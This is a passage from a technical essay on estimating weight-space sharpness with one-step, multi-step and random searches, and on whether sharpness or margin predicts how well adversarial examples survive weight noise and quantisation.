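How good is a single step? Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an error bound for a loss that is convex inside the ball. In the ordinary Euclidean ball the argument is short. Suppose that the curvature is at most $\beta$ in every direction. Convexity means that the step raises the loss by at least $\rho\|g\|$, while no step can raise it by more than $\rho\|g\|+\beta\rho^2/2$. So

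$$\frac{\text{largest rise}}{\text{rise after one step}}\le 1+\frac{\beta\rho}{2\|g\|}.$$

With $\beta=10$, $\rho=0.05$ and a gradient of length 1, one step finds at least 80% of the largest rise. With a gradient of length 0.01, the guarantee drops to about 4%. One step is therefore most reliable where the gradient is large, and least reliable near a minimum of the loss. An attack that has run until the model is very confident in the attacker's label ends close to such a minimum. (The loss of a whole network need not be convex, so in practice the bound is only a guide.)

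### Several steps

A longer search recomputes the gradient as it moves. It is PGD with the roles of weights and pixels exchanged:

1. Start at $v=0$ or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of $\ell$ at $\theta+v$.
3. Move $v$ by a step of length $\alpha$ along that gradient.
4. If $\|v\|$ now exceeds $\rho$, shrink $v$ to length $\rho$.
5. Record the loss, and repeat from step 2 for $K$ steps.
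6. Restart from other random points, and keep the highest loss found anywhere.

In one line, with $\Pi_\rho$ for the shrinking in step 4,

$$v^{k+1}=\Pi_\rho\left(v^k+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta+v^k)}{\|\nabla\ell(\theta+v^k)\|}\right).$$

A search that starts at zero can reach the edge of the ball only if its steps add up to at least the radius, $K\alpha\ge\rho$.

Every point the search visits lies inside the ball, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Finding one perturbation that raises the loss sharply is enough to show that an adversarial example is sharp, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is flat, however many searches are run. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) use this kind of ascent to compare classifiers of particle collisions in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, and point out that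 it may stop at a local maximum. They plot the loss at every step, which shows whether it was still rising when the search ended.

*Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) applies the same scheme to a whole dataset. It uses the term "parameter corruption" for any change to the weights. Its multi-step search starts at zero, takes each step on a new batch of data, and usually runs through the dataset once. On a ResNet-101, a large convolutional network with 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a one-step perturbation of length 0.1 lowered accuracy to 82.8%, while the multi-step perturbation of the same length lowered it to 55.1%. Using only the one-step search would therefore make the model seem much flatter than it is.

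Taking more steps doesn't always do more damage. On PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition dataset, Zhang and colleagues limited the change in each weight to 0.00005. The one-step method lowered the model's score from 74.9 to 70.8, and the multi-step method only to 72.3. Successive steps may partly cancel because they follow different batches. The search also maximises the loss rather than directly lowering the score. With twice the limit, the multi-step method did more damage, lowering the score to 43.6, compared with 52.0 for the one-step method.

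Foret and colleagues also varied the number of search steps, training a separate CIFAR-10 model for each setting. Their sharpness estimate, here the rise in training error, was 0.17 with one step, 0.82 with two, 1.49 with three and 2.26 with five. Both the model and the search changed between settings, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of searching longer. But the estimate rose thirteenfold even though training against a stronger search should, if anything, produce flatter models. They found one step nearly as good as several for most of training, but worse near convergence, as the bound above would suggest.

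Test error on CIFAR-10 stayed between 2.73% and 2.77% in all four settings. A crude search for the worst perturbation can evidently be good enough for training and still measure sharpness poorly, so the success of one-step SAM is not a reason to trust one-step sharpness values.

### A separate ball for each layer

A single ball of radius $\rho$ treats all weights alike, although the weights of one layer may be much larger than those of another. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, gives each layer its own limit. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, allow the perturbation $v_l$ of layer $l$ to reach a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the length of that layer's weights $w_l$:

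$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\quad\text{for every layer } l.$$

They typically set $\gamma$ to 0.005 or 0.01, so a layer may change by half a per cent or one per cent of its own size. The inner step normalises the gradient $g_l$ separately in each layer and scales it to the layer:

$$v_l\leftarrow\Pi_\gamma\left(v_l+\eta\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\right).$$

If a layer's perturbation exceeds its limit, $\Pi_\gamma$ shrinks it back to that limit. By default, Wu and colleagues take a single step with $\eta=\gamma$, which puts every layer's perturbation exactly at its limit.

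To first order, this step raises the loss by

$$\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|.$$

AWP's estimate stays the same when whole layers are rescaled, but not when single neurons are. SAM sets one limit on the size of the perturbation across all layers, so the layers with the steepest gradients receive most of it. AWP limits each layer separately, and even a layer with hardly any gradient moves as far as its limit allows. The two methods can therefore rank the same adversarial examples differently, even when both find the worst perturbation within their limits.

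AWP is a method for adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. In each update, it first attacks every image in a batch, usually with ten PGD steps, and then looks for one weight perturbation that raises the mean loss over the attacked images.

### Attacking the input again for every perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, turned this kind of search into two measures of flatness in the weights. Both use the layer-wise ball, with a relative radius that they call $\xi$, and both apply to the robust loss. Their average-case measure is

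$$\mathbb E_v\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,x+\delta,y)\right]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The maximum over $\delta$ is inside the expectation, so each random weight perturbation requires a new attack on every image. Subtracting the second term, the robust loss at the original weights, keeps a model from counting as sharp merely because its loss is high everywhere.

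They compute it on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, in batches of 128. For each batch, they draw ten random weight perturbations with $\xi=0.5$, which allows each layer to change by up to half the norm of its weights. For each draw, they run a new 20-step PGD attack on the images.

The worst-case measure replaces the average over $v$ with a maximum. Stutz and colleagues start from random perturbations of the weights, $v$, and of every image in the batch, $\delta$, then update both together to raise the loss. After every step they project the images back to within $\epsilon$ and each layer back into its ball. They run 20 steps with ten restarts and keep the worst result. Here $\xi$ is 0.00075, about 670 times smaller than in the average case.

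| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Relative radius $\xi$ | 0.5 | 0.00075 |
| Weight perturbation | 10 random draws per batch | 20 ascent steps, 10 restarts |
| Input | New 20-step attack for each draw | Attacked jointly with the weights |

Generating new adversarial examples for each perturbed model is right for their purpose, which is to measure robustness. Wu and colleagues do the same when they plot the loss around a model. They criticise earlier plots for reusing one set of adversarial examples, because doing so severely underestimates what an attacker could do to the perturbed model.

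Finding new adversarial examples after each weight change is the wrong choice for predicting whether the old ones survive. The measures of Stutz and colleagues would be close to zero even if every small weight change broke all the old examples, as long as an attacker could always find equally strong new ones.

### Random and adversarial directions

Sun and colleagues compared random and gradient-based perturbations of the same size. When all weights may change, both methods move every weight up or down by the same amount. They differ only in the signs, which are random in one method and follow the gradient in the other. The models were two versions of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, and the table gives their percentage accuracy on unattacked images.

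| Change in every weight | ImageNet, random signs | ImageNet, gradient signs | CIFAR-10, random signs | CIFAR-10, gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 72.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2 | unchanged | 93.3 |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2 | unchanged | 36.1 |
| 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |

A recurrent language model was less fragile. At 0.01, even with gradient signs, the logarithm of its perplexity (an error measure for predicting text) rose only from 4.25 to 4.52.

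Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with Gaussian noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight lowered their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.5%. Across the model's roughly 42 million weights, this noise has a total length of about 32, around 320 times that of the multi-step perturbation that cut accuracy to 55.1%.

Both papers explain this with the same theorem. Draw a random direction in a space of $k$ weights, and let $\eta$ be the size of the first-order change in loss along it, divided by the change along the gradient. The density of $\eta$ is proportional to

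$$(1-\eta^2)^{(k-3)/2},\qquad 0\le\eta\le1,$$

which piles up near zero when $k$ is large. This is where the figure of about 1/3,200 for ten million weights comes from. Drawing more samples hardly helps. Even the best of a billion random directions would reach only about 0.2% of the first-order rise that a single gradient step achieves. Random sampling is therefore hopeless as a way to find the worst perturbation.

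Sampling random directions is a good way to estimate the average, though. The error of a sample mean depends on the number of draws and how much the loss varies between them, and the dimension matters only through that variation. Stutz and colleagues used ten draws, and the standard deviation of their average-case measure was at most 0.3 for almost all models. Rothen and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in calling the average over random directions computationally infeasible in high dimensions. They use the maximum from gradient ascent as a stand-in.

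These experiments perturbed the weights to damage a model's performance on a whole dataset. They show how much the direction of a weight change matters, but they don't measure whether any adversarial example survives. Because direction matters so much, a search can find a tiny perturbation that breaks an attack even when random noise hundreds of times longer would almost never break it.

### How the search goes wrong

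Besides taking too few steps, a search can fail because the model is saturated, meaning that the probability $p_t$ it assigns to the attacker's label is almost 1. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor $1-p_t$, which is then close to zero. Take a two-class model with a margin of 10 and therefore an attack loss of $\log(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.00005. Suppose that the worst perturbation in the ball lowers the margin steadily by 12. The margin ends at −2, the attack fails, and the loss reaches 2.1. The straight-line estimate of the rise in loss, $\rho\|g\|$, is only 0.0005, about 4,000 times too small.

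In this example the gradient still points in the right direction, so measuring the loss after the step gives the correct answer even though the formula doesn't. At larger margins the computed gradient can be zero, which leaves the search at its starting point. With a margin of 18, for example, $1-p_t$ is about 0.000000015, which half precision (a common 16-bit number format) rounds to zero, making the gradient zero too. One remedy is to search for the perturbation that lowers the margin most, instead of the one that raises cross-entropy most, because the gradient of the margin doesn't contain the factor $1-p_t$.

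Saturation could make sharpness appear to predict survival even if the true worst-case sharpness had no predictive value. The searches that fail are those on examples with large margins, which are also the examples most likely to survive noise. A failed search gives a low sharpness value, so examples measured as flat would survive more often.

SAM's perturbation is also noisy because it is computed from one batch. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2025), in *VASSO*, point out that the worst perturbation for one batch can be harmless or even helpful for another. To first order, this happens whenever the inner product of the two batches' gradients is zero or negative, $g_1\cdot g_2\le0$. They measured a gradient signal-to-noise ratio between 0.01 and 0.1 while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In a three-dimensional simulation with similar noise, the perturbations from different batches spread almost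 uniformly over the sphere. When they trained models with the perturbation taken from a different batch than the one used for the update, SAM's advantage over ordinary training almost vanished.

The gradient for a single fixed adversarial example is exact if the model is deterministic, because there is no batch to sample. The problem returns when someone saves time by computing one perturbation for a batch of adversarial examples and recording how much each example's loss rises. An example whose gradient opposes the batch's would get a negative sharpness, regardless of how sharp it is.

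The ranking of examples by sharpness may depend on the radius $\rho$. Suppose that example A has a gradient of length 1 and no curvature, while example B has a gradient of length 0.2 and a curvature of 10 along it. The loss of A rises by $\rho$ and that of B by $0.2\rho+5\rho^2$. A is therefore sharper at $\rho=0.05$ (0.05 against about 0.02), but B is sharper at $\rho=0.5$ (1.35 against 0.5).

Stutz and colleagues compared whole models and found that worst-case flatness is sensitive to the radius. Random fluctuations during training hid the changes they wanted to measure when the radius was very small, while a large radius quickly drove the loss to unreasonably high values and made the relation between flatness and robust loss less clear. Retraining the same baseline model changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1, so differences of that size between models may mean little. They did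 not test how the radius affects the ranking of single adversarial examples.

The noise level gives a sensible radius. To first order, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each weight changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation $s\|g\|$, and a SAM step of radius $\rho=s$ raises the loss by $s\|g\|$. A radius of two or three times $s$ therefore covers most of the noise's movement along the gradient. A radius equal to the total length of the noise vector would allow perturbations that random noise practically never produces. A careful study would still report the ranking at several radii.

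### What the search costs

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so computing a gradient, which requires both, takes about as long as three forward passes. The approximate computation times for one fixed adversarial example are as follows.

| Method | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| One gradient step, then the loss at the new weights | 4 |
| 10 random perturbations | 10 |
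| 100 random perturbations | 100 |
| 20 ascent steps with 10 restarts | 600 |

The practical difference is larger than the table shows, because a worst-case search is much harder to run on many examples at once. Thousands of adversarial examples can share the same random perturbation, so one noisy copy of a model can process them together. In a worst-case search, each example needs its own perturbation and therefore its own copy of the weights.

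Random sampling loses its computational advantage over worst-case search when the input is attacked again for each draw. In the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, ten draws with a 20-step attack each take 200 gradient computations per image. Their worst-case search also takes 200, because one backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the image. In adversarial training, an extra weight step adds little computation compared with the attacks that training already requires. Wu and colleagues report that AWP adds about 8% to the training time, whereas SAM roughly doubles the computation for each update in ordinary training.

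The compute needed for the search also limits when sharpness is useful as a predictor. If the noise is known and easy to simulate, running an adversarial example on 100 noisy models measures its survival rate directly, and a 600-pass search takes more compute than those runs. Sharpness can then save compute only if it is estimated in very few passes, such as with a single gradient step or a handful of random draws.

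## Why should low sharpness predict survival, and when does the argument fail?

The argument that low sharpness predicts survival uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates the attack loss near the original weights by its slope and curvature. This approximation is accurate when the noise is small. If noise in the weights barely raises the loss, the model should still give the attacker's label. The argument can fail at this last step, because how much the loss can rise before the label changes depends on the margin.

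### From weight noise to a rise in loss

With the gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$ of the attack loss, a small weight change $v$ gives

$$\ell(\theta+v)\approx\ell(\theta)+g\cdot v+\tfrac12\,v^\top Hv.$$

Now let $v$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every weight.

1. The term $g\cdot v$ averages to zero, because each weight is as likely to move up as down.
2. The last term is a sum of $\tfrac12H_{ij}v_iv_j$ over all pairs of weights. The noise in different weights is independent, so $v_iv_j$ averages to zero when $i\neq j$ and to $s^2$ when $i=j$.
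3. Only the diagonal of $H$ is left:

$$\mathbb E\left[\ell(\theta+v)\right]\approx\ell(\theta)+\frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

Jacobson and colleagues use this derivation to show that more noise raises the expected loss if the trace is positive. For cross-entropy on a ReLU network, the trace is nonnegative at every input because the exact formula of Ibayashi and colleagues has the form of a variance. The worst weight change of length $r$ raises the loss by about $r\|g\|$ unless the gradient $g$ is close to zero.

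The rise in loss also varies between draws, with a standard deviation of about $s\|g\|$, which shrinks more slowly than the average rise as the noise gets smaller. Suppose the trace is 2,000 and the gradient has length 20. At $s=0.01$ the loss rises by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At $s=0.001$ the average rise is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.02, twenty times the average rise. Whether a small draw of noise breaks an attack therefore depends mainly on the gradient, which average sharpness does not measure. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) contains a similar warning about training with weight noise, where the first-order term averages to zero but can still have large effects.

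### From a rise in loss to a changed label

A targeted attack fails when its margin $m$ falls below zero. With two classes, the attack loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so the attack fails when the loss exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$. With $k$ classes, a loss below $\log 2$ guarantees success, because the attacker's label then has more than half the probability, and a loss above $\log k$ guarantees failure. Between $\log 2$ and $\log k$, the result depends on how the other labels share the remaining probability. A rise of 0.3 therefore doesn't stop an attack whose loss starts at 0.05, but it does stop a two-class attack whose loss starts at 0.5.

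Low average sharpness does guarantee a high survival rate if the initial loss is low too. An attack can fail only on draws where the loss is at least $\log 2$. Since cross-entropy is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen:

$$1-S(x')\le\frac{\mathbb E\left[\ell(\theta+v)\right]}{\log2}=\frac{\ell(\theta)+S_{\text{avg}}(x')}{\log 2}.$$

For example, an attack with a loss of 0.05 and an average sharpness of 0.02 fails on at most 10% of noise draws. But high sharpness doesn't guarantee failure, because a few extreme draws can account for most of the average.

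*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) gives a similar condition in terms of probabilities. Rounding a model's weights cannot change its predicted label if every class probability moves by less than half the gap between the top two. If the attacker's label has probability 0.70 and the next most likely label has 0.20, the attack survives any rounding that moves each probability by less than 0.25. A larger change does not necessarily break an attack, since probability may shift between labels other than the top two.

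### A two-class example

A small model shows how the margin and sharpness interact. Suppose that noise affects only the last layer, and that one weight vector $w$ turns the features $\phi$ into the margin, $m=w\cdot\phi$. The noise shifts the margin by $v\cdot\phi$, which is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\|\phi\|$. (The same fact about Gaussian last-layer weights appears in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026).) The survival rate is therefore

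$$S(x')=\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s\,\|\phi\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The weight change of length $r$ that weakens the attack most points against the features and lowers the margin by $r\|\phi\|$. The table sets $s$, $r$ and $\|\phi\|$ to 1. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment.

| Margin | Survival rate | Worst-case sharpness of attack loss | Worst-case sharpness of true-label loss | Average sharpness of either loss |
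|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Lower worst-case sharpness of the attack loss goes with better survival, as predicted. For the true-label loss the relation is reversed, and the most durable example is the sharpest. At a margin of 4, the correct label has a probability of only 0.02, and its loss rises by almost one for every unit of margin, while the attack loss is nearly flat. An experiment that measures the worst-case sharpness of the true-label loss would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about survival, and "the loss is flat at the attacked input" means little unless we know which label the loss refers to.

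Average sharpness is the same for both losses because the last-layer Hessian doesn't depend on the label. For the same reason, average sharpness doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The curvature, $p(1-p)\|\phi\|^2$, is 0.105 at margins of both 2 and −2. (This is half the earlier figure of 0.21 because the model here has one weight vector instead of two.) At a margin of −2, the attack fails on the original model and works on only 2% of noisy ones. Any test of average sharpness should therefore leave out attacks that fail before the noise is added.

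The average is misleading in a different way for untargeted attacks, where the attack loss is the negative of the true-label loss. At a margin of 2, noise lowers the attack loss by 0.06 on average, so the attack appears stronger. But it always worked without noise, and with noise it fails on 2% of draws.

Sharpness can also provide information that the margin lacks, because among examples with equal margins, the sharper ones are more fragile. For example, if we keep the margin at 2 but double the length of the features, the survival rate falls to 0.84 and the worst-case sharpness of the attack loss rises from 0.19 to 0.57.

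When margins differ, this ranking can fail even with the right loss and an exact search. The example with doubled features has a sharpness of 0.57 and survives 84% of the time, while the example in the table with a margin of 0.5 has a lower sharpness, 0.50, but survives only 69% of the time.

### The margin as a rival predictor

The survival formula suggests a better predictor than either the margin or sharpness alone, namely the margin divided by its sensitivity to noise. For noise in a whole network, the sensitivity is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to all the weights:

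$$S(x')\approx\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s\,\|\nabla_\theta m\|}\right).$$

This holds if the margin is nearly linear over the range of the noise. With two classes, the gradient norm of the attack loss is $1-p_t$ times that of the margin, where $p_t$ is the probability of the attacker's label. We can therefore calculate the ratio from one gradient of the attack loss and the model's output. The gradient norm, which is worst-case sharpness in a very small ball, is only one of the quantities needed for the prediction.

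The best evidence on the margin comes from models with rounded weights, tested on ordinary inputs rather than adversarial ones. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score answers to choose the better of two. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and recorded which choices changed. They model the probability that a choice changes as $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, which is the formula above with the margin's sign reversed. Here $m$ is the difference between the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change in that difference.

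Between 89% and 100% of flipped decisions had a margin below $2\sigma$. On held-out data, a flipped decision had a smaller margin than an unflipped one in 92.7% of random pairs (an AUC of 0.927, where 0.5 is chance). Across models, the share of decisions with a margin below $2\sigma$ correlated with the flip rate at 0.96, compared with 0.78 for $\sigma$ alone. How far rounding moves the scores relative to the margins is evidently a better predictor of flips than the movement alone.

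The Gaussian formula was less accurate about the number of flips. It predicted too many in all 30 combinations of scoring model and rounding method, typically by 20% to 45%. For language models that judge answers by generating a verdict, it could predict too few. In one case it predicted 23.6% flips and 37.6% occurred. Shewale and colleagues also use one $\sigma$ for all the comparisons a model makes. In the two-class example, this means assuming that all inputs have features of the same length, so their results don't show whether a separate sensitivity for each input would improve the ranking.

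Rounding one reward model changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became correct. An attack success rate could likewise stay the same while many individual attacks stop working and others start.

When the weight change is too large, margins no longer reliably predict which labels will change. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted image classifiers to 8-bit versions with several standard tools. For ResNet-50, three of the four conversions kept the accuracy within a percentage point and changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the labels. The original margin predicted which labels changed with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97 across all four. But conversion badly reduced the accuracy of two smaller networks, and for those the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. In the most extreme case, 98% of the labels changed,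 including many confident ones. Rane had stated in advance that the margin would predict label changes for every conversion, and reports that this was wrong.

Rounding may also shift margins in one direction. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a decision model's margin after weight rounding was close to the original margin plus a constant. The constant was −0.02 at 8 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, so heavy rounding reduced the preferred option's lead on average. With many classes, even weight errors that average to zero could cause this, because the margin compares the top option with its strongest rival, and random errors tend to raise the highest of several scores. The two-class example doesn't capture this effect. The original margin still separated changed from unchanged decisions with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the compression method.

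In language models, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already reported that quantised models were more likely to change their answers when the gap between the top two options was small. None of these experiments concerns adversarial examples, but they provide a strong baseline that sharpness has to improve on. The gap takes one forward pass to compute and often reaches an AUC above 0.9.

### Random noise rarely finds the worst direction

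Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $s\sqrt d$ but moves only about $s$ along any one direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out the consequences for noise in the input of a linear classifier. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance to the nearest error is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, regardless of the dimension. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, over 20 times that distance.

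The same geometry applies to the weights if the margin is roughly linear in them. The nearest weight change that breaks an attack is then at a distance of

$$D=s\,\Phi^{-1}\left(S(x')\right).$$

If an adversarial example survives 99% of noise draws at $s=0.001$ in a network with ten million weights, some weight change of length 0.0023 breaks it, although the noise it usually survives has a length of about 3.2. An example that survives 99.9% of draws is hardly safer from a deliberate change, because one of length 0.0031 breaks it. A search over all weight changes up to the length of the noise would break both examples and nearly every other attack, so it couldn't distinguish the attacks that survive random noise from those that don't.

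This doesn't depend entirely on linearity. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error region of any shape. Applied to weights, it implies that if an attack fails on 1% of noisy copies of the model, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $2.33s$ of a copy on which it fails.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for linear classifiers, random input noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change a label, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The gap can be smaller in the weights of a deep network. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) perturbed the weights of a trained ResNet-18 and found that random changes had to be roughly 100 times as long as worst-case ones to raise the training loss equally, compared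 with about 3,300 for the square root of the network's 11 million weights.

Curvature could explain most of the difference. Near a minimum of the training loss, the ratio of the two lengths should be about $\sqrt{d\,\lambda_{\max}/\mathrm{Tr}(H)}$, so a ratio of 100 would mean that the trace is about 1,000 times the largest eigenvalue. The loss on a large dataset can curve in that many directions. But for a single input with ten classes, the part of the curvature that comes from softmax spans at most nine directions, so the ratio for one adversarial example may be considerably closer to $\sqrt d$.

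Random sampling can completely miss worst-case failures. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on chips that compute inside their memory, where checks during writing keep each weight's error within a fixed limit. The worst combination of permitted errors drove the classification error on representative networks close to 100%, but 100,000 random simulations did not come close to finding it. This could help a model's owner, who could choose a tiny weight change that stops a known adversarial example from working. But an event that doesn't occur in 100,000 random draws hardly matters for predicting survival under random noise.

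### Bounds on the margin

One can also bound the change in the margin directly, without going through the loss. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, do this for networks in which every weight may change by up to $\epsilon_w$. The last layer is the simplest case. Changing each weight by at most $\epsilon_w$ moves a class score by at most $\epsilon_w\|\phi\|_1$, where $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. In the worst case the attacker's score falls by this amount while its rival's rises by as much, so

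$$|\text{change in margin}|\le2\,\epsilon_w\,\|\phi\|_1.$$

If an earlier layer $N$ changes instead, the error passes through the layers above it and may grow on the way:

$$|\text{change in margin}|\le\epsilon_w\,\|w_t-w_r\|_1\,\|\phi_{N-1}\|_1\prod_{l=N+1}^{L-1}\|W_l\|.$$

Here $\phi_{N-1}$ are the values entering layer $N$, $w_t$ and $w_r$ are the last-layer weights of the attacker's label and a rival label, and $\|W_l\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit of layer $l$. Tsai and colleagues are concerned with correct labels, but the bounds hold for any input and any pair of labels. An adversarial example therefore survives every permitted weight change if its margin exceeds the bound for every rival.

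Like the two-class example and relative sharpness, the bounds depend on the size of the features and the similarity of the competing labels' weights. But they are very pessimistic as predictions for random noise. Suppose the last layer has 512 features, each equal to 0.5. With $\epsilon_w=0.001$, the bound on the change in margin is 0.51. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight changes the margin by only about 0.016, so an attack with a margin of 0.05 would survive 99.9% of draws. The gap widens in deeper networks because the bound multiplies the norms of successive layers.

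Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST classifier with the bound on the margin change added to its loss, along with a penalty on the sizes of the weight matrices. When they attacked the weights with 200 steps of gradient ascent at various strengths, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength was about twice that of an ordinary model. The classifier also lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary model when they rounded the weights to 2 bits. These tests used clean images, so they show that correct labels became more durable. The same training could make an attacker's label more durable too, because the bound doesn't depend on whether a label is correct.

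### Confidence can look like flatness

Scaling up the last layer, as the comparison of sharpness measures showed, makes a model look flatter but leaves survival rates under proportional noise in that layer unchanged. The noise in the margin then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_jw_j^2\phi_j^2}.$$

Scaling the layer multiplies the margin and the change that noise causes in it by the same factor. For example, if the margin is 2, noise moves it by 1, and the worst change in the perturbation ball lowers it by 1, then multiplying the layer by 5 makes all three numbers five times larger. The survival rate stays at 0.98, but the worst-case sharpness of the attack loss drops from 0.19 to 0.007.

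Adaptive sharpness doesn't prevent this, as the ball in the example is already adaptive. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear model that classifies all its training data correctly. Its adaptive sharpness falls towards zero as they scale up the weights. But scaling up the weights raises sharpness at predictions that the worst perturbation can overturn. With a margin of 0.5 and a worst change of 1, multiplying the layer by 5 raises the sharpness from 0.5 to 2.5.

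This can reverse the order of two examples even on the same model. Suppose A has a margin of 2 and a sensitivity of 1, and B has a margin of 3 and a sensitivity of 1.8, where sensitivity means both the standard deviation of the noise in the margin and the worst drop. A's survival rate is 0.98 and B's is 0.95.

| Last layer multiplied by | Sharpness of A | Sharpness of B | Sharper example |
|---|---|---|---|
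| 1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | B |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | A |

B is the more fragile example in both rows. Sharpness ranks the two examples correctly for the original layer but wrongly for the scaled one. For each example, the margin divided by its sensitivity is the same in both rows, and this ratio ranks the two correctly in both.

Under fixed-size noise, scaling up the last layer makes adversarial examples more likely to survive, because the margins grow and the noise in that layer doesn't. In this case, the drop in sharpness correctly predicts better survival.

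Training can also produce similar differences in scale unintentionally. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, explains that as the weights grow and the loss approaches zero, the exponential terms in cross-entropy shrink faster than the weights grow, so the curvature falls. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) traces the same decline to $\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$, the factor that also appears in relative sharpness. Granziol tested the idea with logistic regression on MNIST, using weight decay to keep the weights small. Increasing the weight decay from zero to 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1%, but it also raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8, so the more accurate model was sharper. Comparing the sharpness of attacks across models trained with different amounts of weight decay could therefore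 give a misleading ranking.

### Training against random or worst-case changes

If survival under random noise depends on average behaviour, then training against random weight changes should protect a model's outputs better than training against worst-case ones. Jacobson and colleagues compared the two with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added random noise to the weights at every training step in one method, and used SAM for worst-case changes in the other. They tried several strengths of each and measured accuracy on clean test images with noise in the weights. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best setting.

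| Weight noise at test time | Ordinary training | Random perturbation | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 |

SAM gave higher accuracy at low noise, and random perturbation gave higher accuracy at high noise, but SAM's advantage at low noise came mostly from its higher accuracy without noise. At a noise level of 0.02, the best SAM model lost 1.2 percentage points and the best randomly perturbed model lost 1.0, so neither was clearly more durable. At 0.05, they lost 13.8 and 7.0 points, respectively.

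Simulations of two kinds of analog memory showed the same pattern. On the more precise memory, SAM reached 80.3% accuracy, random perturbation 79.0% and ordinary training 79.3%. The ordinary model lost no accuracy from the hardware noise, so the noise did no measurable damage. On the noisier memory, random perturbation reached 74.0%, SAM 68.4% and ordinary training 65.6%.

SAM's poor results at high noise may reflect a problem with training more than a flaw in worst-case sharpness as a measure. At large radii, its gradients became so small that training stalled. Increasing the radius gradually during training raised SAM's accuracy at a noise level of 0.07 from 53.6% to 60.2%. Random perturbation also improved, from 61.4% to 65.3%, and remained more accurate than SAM.

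The best random perturbation in training was also larger than the test noise in every case. For test noise of 0.07, training with noise of 0.07 gave 59.4%, and training with 0.08 gave 61.4%. Matching the training noise to the test noise gave roughly the lowest loss under noise on the training images, but not on new ones.

Flatness on the training images didn't reliably carry over to the test images either. In plots of the loss around the trained weights, one randomly perturbed model was flatter than every SAM model on the training set, but two SAM models were flatter than it on the test set. An attacked input is further from the training data than an ordinary test image, so sharpness has to be measured at the attacked input itself.

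## Is the loss flat or sharp where attacks end up?

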